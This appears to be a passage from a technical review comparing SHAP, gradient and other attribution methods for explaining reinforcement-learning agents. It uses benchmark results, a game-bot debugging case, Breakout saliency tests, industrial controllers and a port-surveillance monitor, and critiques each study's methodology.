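For the four games without images, TabularSHAP came first in seven of eight results when the test replaced features with zeros, but in only one of eight when it added noise. With noise, LIME came first in four results and the methods that work backwards through the network came first in three. On Cart Pole, adding noise to TabularSHAP's highest-scoring features changed the output less than adding it to the lowest-scoring ones (0.452 against 0.522), so its ranking was worse than random on that test.

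Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the noise tests, which they consider imprecise. A simpler explanation is that the trees learned only which action the agent takes. AIM and AUM count only whether that action changes, but PGI and PGU measure how far the network's output moves, and the trees were never given that information. A tree's prediction is also constant between its thresholds, so it is a poor guide to the effect of small changes. TabularSHAP may therefore be good for finding which inputs decide the action but bad for measuring how sensitive the network is to them.

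Integrated gradients and GradientSHAP performed almost identically, as expected of two closely related methods. Their AIM and AUM results differed by at most 0.022 across the four games. DeepSHAP did slightly better than both on Lunar Lander and clearly worse on Cart Pole, where its AIM was 0.377, compared with 0.268 for GradientSHAP and 0.260 for integrated gradients.

The Flappy Bird results show how fragile such tests can be. The agent flaps about once for every ten times it does nothing. Zeroing the highest-scoring features should preserve the action less often than zeroing the lowest-scoring ones, but this held only for TabularSHAP. The other six methods showed the opposite. (The paper's text misstates the direction of this comparison, but its table is clear.) One possible reason for the reversed results is that zero is not a neutral value for every input in this game, in which case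 the choice of zero lowers the methods' scores.

The benchmark also ranks signed scores both by value and by absolute value, and keeps the better result. SARFA and perturbation saliency do not benefit from this because their scores are all positive, which makes the two rankings the same. The paper concludes that gradient-based methods are more faithful than perturbation-based ones. The results for SARFA and perturbation saliency support this, but LIME also perturbs the input, and it won half of the noise comparisons.

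The image tests covered five methods, leaving out LIME and TabularSHAP. On Breakout, DeepSHAP was well ahead on AIM, where lower is better, with 0.162 compared with 0.253 to 0.292 for the other four. The three methods that work backwards through the network had an AUM of 0.630 to 0.655, compared with 0.387 for perturbation saliency and 0.270 for SARFA. On Pong, every method had an AUM between 0.148 and 0.169. Picking at random from Pong's six actions would match the original choice about 0.167 of the time, so no method found pixels the agent did not need, and the small differences between methods mean little.

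DeepSHAP was the most stable method in three games, integrated gradients in two and TabularSHAP in one. GradientSHAP was the least stable of the five methods in both image games. Its instability in Pong was 5.49, compared with 0.76 for integrated gradients, probably because it draws its samples at random. High stability doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because a method that gave every state the same scores would be perfectly stable, and a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly near a decision boundary.

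### Timing, and a ground truth within reach

The researchers also timed the methods on a desktop processor. In Lunar Lander, every method took less than 0.15 seconds per state. In the basketball game, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds, presumably not counting the time to train the trees, while GradientSHAP and LIME averaged around 10 seconds, which is surprisingly slow for a four-layer network. The paper does not give the number of draws, but if GradientSHAP used 200 for each of the 52 actions, it needed 10,400 gradient evaluations at about a millisecond each. On Breakout, DeepSHAP was the fastest at 0.234 seconds.

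The benchmark does not include exact Shapley values, although computing them was feasible for the small games. Cart Pole's 4 inputs allow 16 coalitions and Lunar Lander's 8 allow 256, so with 100 background observations an exact explanation of one Lunar Lander state takes 25,600 forward passes. The published results mix how well each shortcut approximates SHAP with how well SHAP itself does on these tests, and exact values would have separated the two. The paper also gives no error bars and tests only one agent per game, so readers cannot tell whether a difference of a few hundredths would persist if the agents were retrained.

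### A bug in a fighting game

Xiong and colleagues also used TabularSHAP to debug a computer-controlled fighter in another NetEase game, Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players use a special skill immediately after a basic attack, but the bot attacked twice before using the skill, and the engineers wanted to know why.

They first plotted SHAP values over many matches and found that the bot's use of the skill depended mainly on sensible factors, such as whether the skill was available and whether the opponent was on the ground. Then they explained the single moment when the bot attacked a second time. The largest contribution against the skill came from an input that wrongly marked it as unavailable. After an attack, a programming error made the game treat the bot as no longer on the ground, which blocked the skill. Once the engineers fixed the error, the bot learned the expert combination.

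This is better evidence than a plausible-looking plot, because the explanation led the engineers to a specific fault and repairing it changed the policy's behaviour. It does not show that SHAP was needed, because the engineers did not try a gradient or the simpler test of running the policy again with the availability input switched on.

### Erasing pixels while the agent plays

In a Hamburg master's thesis, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) tested plain gradients, which XRL-Bench left out, but not SHAP. The thesis mentions SHAP only as related work and notes that it can take a great deal of computation. Helmboldt compared eight ways of making saliency maps for two Breakout agents, both double deep Q-networks, a variant of DQN. The agents had the same architecture, but one scored 38 points and the other 380. Only the better one received a signal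 during training when it lost a life.

Most deletion tests measure the output for single frames. Helmboldt let the agent play whole games with part of the picture missing:

1. Compute the saliency map for the current frames and the action the agent would take.
2. Erase the highest-scoring pixels, up to 10 per cent of the picture.
3. Let the agent choose its action from the altered frames, and continue the game.
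4. Find the smallest percentage of erased pixels that cuts the score to 5 per cent of normal.

| Method | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradient | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME, first segmentation | not reached | 1.4% |
| LIME, second segmentation | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Grad-CAM | not reached | 2.7% |
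| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

The gradient methods were about 30 times faster than LIME and RISE, and each produced a map in less than 1/24 of a second, fast enough to keep up with the game. RISE ran the network on 8,000 altered inputs per map, while SmoothGrad used 50 noisy copies of the input. Plain gradients performed almost as well as RISE with a small fraction of the computation, which is better than their reputation for noisy maps would suggest.

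The winning method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), erased the ball. Half a per cent of an 84-by-84 picture is about 35 pixels, and an agent can't play Breakout without knowing where the ball is, so a method does well on this test mostly by finding the ball quickly. RISE and LIME erased bricks and left the ball and paddle visible, yet the agents' performance still collapsed. Helmboldt takes this as evidence that the agents use the bricks as reference points. The recolouring experiment described earlier, in which DQN agents also failed when the bricks changed colour, supports this reading, but the erased bricks may simply have confused the agents by leaving a hole where none could occur in play.

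SmoothGrad's failure is harder to interpret. The method mostly marked empty black areas, where erasing a pixel changes nothing. But a network can be very sensitive to such an area, because a bright spot there would look like a ball. A gradient also responds to what could be added to the picture, while the test only measures the effect of removing what is already there.

The numbers are also rough, because the agent played only one episode for each method and percentage, and the weak agent sometimes scored twice its normal result with pixels missing. LRP's 0.3 per cent for that agent comes from a brief dip, after which scores rose to as much as 35 per cent of normal. There is also no curve for randomly chosen pixels to compare with the eight curves. Helmboldt recommends using LRP and RISE together because the two kinds of method highlight different objects. The test addresses faithfulness,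 but because it uses the final score, it measures what the agent needs to succeed, not what explains a single action.

### The compressed-air controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* comes closest to comparing plain gradients and SHAP on the same industrial controller. The system is a tool factory's compressed-air supply, with one fixed-speed and two variable-speed compressors of 30 kW each. The researchers trained the agent with PPO in a simulator built from two weeks of measurements. On a representative day of recorded demand, the agent used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller.

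They explained four versions of the agent. The label 3C3F, for example, means three compressors and demand forecasts for the next three five-second steps. That version's seven inputs are the pressure, the three forecasts and the current level of each compressor.

| | Gradient saliency | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| States explained | 800, generated at random | 120, generated at random |
| Background data | none | 1,024 states |
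| Summary | mean absolute derivative | mean absolute SHAP value |
| Time | not reported | not reported |

The researchers do not name the SHAP method they used. If it evaluated every coalition, the 3C3F version needed 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 forward passes per state, or about 16 million in all. Gradient saliency needs one forward and one backward pass per state, or 1,600 passes for 800 states.

Despite that difference in computation, the two methods ranked the inputs largely the same way. Both put pressure first in all four versions, usually followed by the first forecast, with the compressor levels near the bottom. The exception was 3C3F, where SHAP ranked the level of compressor 1 above the first forecast, while the gradient ranked the forecast above every compressor level.

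The methods may have mostly agreed because the policy responds almost linearly to some inputs. In the 3C1F version, the SHAP values for pressure and for the first forecast lie close to straight lines when plotted against the readings, and for a linear policy SHAP adds only the feature's typical value to what the slope already shows. The plots for the compressor levels were noisier and slightly curved, with a sharper peak for the fixed-speed machine. A curve or a step can give a feature a sizeable SHAP value but a small gradient at most states. The researchers suspect interactions between the inputs. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement, because the two rankings come from different sets of states and the study reports no margin of error.

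The gradient also separated pressure from the other inputs more sharply than SHAP did, because the inputs had different ranges. The gradient measures the effect of a one-unit change, but normalised pressure ranged only from about −0.3 to +0.3, while the forecast ranged from 0 to 1. If both inputs are spread evenly over their ranges, multiplying each slope by the input's standard deviation would cut the ratio of pressure's score to the forecast's by 40 per cent, with almost no extra computation.

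The researchers also computed SHAP values for an agent after only five rounds of training. Compressor 1 now ranked first, ahead of pressure, which they describe as an incorrect identification. The ranking may have been correct, because a barely trained network can depend mainly on the wrong input, and a faithful explanation should show that. When they argue that attributions are meaningful only for a competent policy, they are judging attributions by whether they agree with engineering sense, which tests plausibility.

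The researchers did run the controller directly on chosen inputs, varying the forecast while holding the pressure at values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. The output rose smoothly with demand when there was one compressor, but in jumps when there were three, as the agent brought in more machines. These runs are good evidence about the controller, but the researchers did not use them to check the size or order of either set of attributions. Both sets also cover only the current inputs, although the network includes an LSTM, which can carry information from one step to the next. The study does not describe what memory the network had when it received the randomly generated states.

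### The production scheduler

The other industrial comparison comes from a household-appliance factory in Germany. A first station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which wait in a buffer until one of four assembly stations needs them. The agent chooses which type to make next, in lots of 50. Its inputs include, for each type, the demand over the next 24 hours, the demand over the whole planning period, how long the stock will last, and whether the last lot was of that type.

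Fischer and colleagues explained 103 of the agent's decisions with DeepSHAP and with Input × Gradient. Before looking at the scores, they wrote down what they expected to find:

- **Shortage:** high demand or low stock of a product should favour making it, and a shortage of another product should count against it.
- **Changeover:** if the last lot was of one type, the agent should tend to make the same type again, because switching takes effort.

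The agent made only four of the eight products in this period. The table shows how far the scores matched the two expectations.

| Product | DeepSHAP, shortage | DeepSHAP, changeover | Input × Gradient, shortage | Input × Gradient, changeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 7 | partly | partly | yes, but small scores | no |
| 8 | yes | yes | weakly | no |

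DeepSHAP did better, and the researchers judged it more suitable for the factory, but they acknowledge that they did not assess fidelity. Writing down expectations in advance is better than making up an explanation after seeing the plot, but here it tests whether the explanation matches what the people who wrote the reward expected, rather than how the network makes decisions. If the agent had learned to follow a fixed weekly pattern that happened to coincide with shortages, an explanation that credited low stock would pass and an accurate one would fail.

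The expectations were also flexible. A flag for the last product should raise the chance of making that product again, unless another product is running short, in which case it should lower it. High demand for product 1 counted in favour of making product 8, which looks wrong. The researchers reconciled this with their expectation by noting that the demand covered the whole planning period and that product 8 may have been more urgent. That may be true, but an expectation that fits either a positive or a negative effect is hard to refute. Some expectations also came from examining the same 103 decisions that the methods then explained.

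Part of DeepSHAP's advantage may come from how the researchers displayed the scores. They plotted DeepSHAP's score for every decision, coloured by the value of the input, so a reader could check high and low stock separately. For Input × Gradient, they listed only one number per input, apparently an average. They count this lack of detail as a weakness of the method, but Input × Gradient also produces a score for every decision, so they could have plotted its scores the same way.

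Input × Gradient also gives a flag a score of 0 whenever the flag is 0, whatever the network does with it. Product 8 accounted for 13 lots, so the flag for "last lot was product 8" was 0 in nearly nine decisions out of ten, and its average score is about an eighth of its typical score when the flag is 1. DeepSHAP compares each flag with background data, so it can give a nonzero score when the last lot was not product 8. This difference may partly explain why Input × Gradient missed the changeover pattern for products 7 and 8, although it found the pattern for product 1, which the agent made less often than product 8. Subtracting a typical value from each input before multiplying would remove much of this limitation without SHAP.

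As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis for another week, in which the agent made only products 4 and 5. DeepSHAP matched the expectations again. Input × Gradient gave some stock levels opposite signs for the two products, which the researchers treat as a contradiction. But opposite signs would be correct if the scores explain probabilities and the agent is choosing between only two actions, because anything that makes one more likely must make the other less likely.

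It is also unclear whether the scores explain the original network or only a copy of it. The original used custom software that neither explanation tool could read, so the researchers rebuilt the network and copied the weights. The copy chose a different action in 5 cases, which an exact copy would not do unless the original sometimes picked actions at random. The study gives no timings, and without a deletion test or exact Shapley values, its results cannot show which method described the scheduler better.

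### Monitoring a port-surveillance agent

In a simulated port, a policy trained with PPO receives an image in which coloured pixels mark vessels, obstacles and targets, and chooses whether a vessel moves up, down, left or right. Iriarte and colleagues built a monitor, FADMON, to raise an alarm when this policy's attributions change. It uses GradientSHAP with 200 background observations. They chose that number by drawing 100 background sets of each candidate size and measuring how much the attributions varied.

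FADMON then works as follows:

1. Rescale the attributions to the range seen in normal operation.
2. Keep the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the scores in each picture, and sort them.
3. Compare the sorted scores with those from normal operation, using a statistical test for differences between two distributions.
4. Raise an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The researchers tested the monitor on one normal scenario and six altered ones, with 300 pictures in each. Three of the altered scenarios added obstacles and three confined the vessels. They compared the monitor with two simpler ones, one applying the same kind of test to the pictures and the other to the policy's action probabilities. The table gives mean p-values over 30 runs. A monitor raises an alarm only if the p-value is below 0.05.

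| Monitor | Normal | More obstacles | Vessels hemmed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 0.757 | 0.059, 0.007, 0.003 | 0.132, 0.066, 0.209 |
| Action probabilities | 0.650 | 0.008, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
| Attributions (FADMON) | 0.553 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |

The attributions detected every change, but so did the action probabilities, which the policy produces anyway. For detection alone, GradientSHAP added computation without a clear benefit. Iriarte and colleagues argue that GradientSHAP is useful because a person can inspect its maps after an alarm. In the altered scenarios, the maps had weaker scores overall and conflicting signs on different targets. The researchers infer from this that the policy was trying to reach several targets at once, but they did not test the inference by removing a target.

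Sorting the scores also discards their positions. If the policy began to respond to obstacles exactly as it used to respond to targets, the sorted list could stay the same and FADMON would raise no alarm. The p-values are also probably too low, because the researchers tuned a setting of each test to separate the normal scenario from the altered ones, apparently on the same data.

In a plain-language summary of their work, Iriarte and colleagues list the need for stronger hardware as a caveat. They recommend integrated gradients for live use but give no running times, so a port operator cannot tell from the study how much stronger the hardware must be, or whether integrated gradients would avoid the problem. The study has no plain-gradient comparison and no test of whether the attributions are faithful.

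### Applications with only one side of the comparison

Many applications, including some in Saulières's survey and in the robot and driving experiments discussed earlier, have an explanation from only one of the two families of methods. Fischer and colleagues describe another, in which Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023) trained an agent to divide a communications network's capacity among services. Part of the agent's reward came from a combination of SHAP values and entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so that training favoured decisions with clearer explanations. Using SHAP during training, and not only to explain the finished agent, requires many more explanations, so computing time matters far more.

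| Domain | Methods applied | Missing for a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, cranes, emergency control of power grids | SHAP | gradients |
| Robot arm that moves a lever | KernelSHAP, causal SHAP | gradients |
| Simulated walking and swimming robots | KernelSHAP | gradients |
| Network capacity | SHAP, as part of the reward | gradients |
| Simulated motorway driving | plain gradients, blur maps | SHAP |
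| Port surveillance | GradientSHAP | plain gradients, KernelSHAP |

The gap for the walking and swimming robots would be the easiest to fill, because Engelhardt and colleagues have already measured how much return each agent loses without each sensor.
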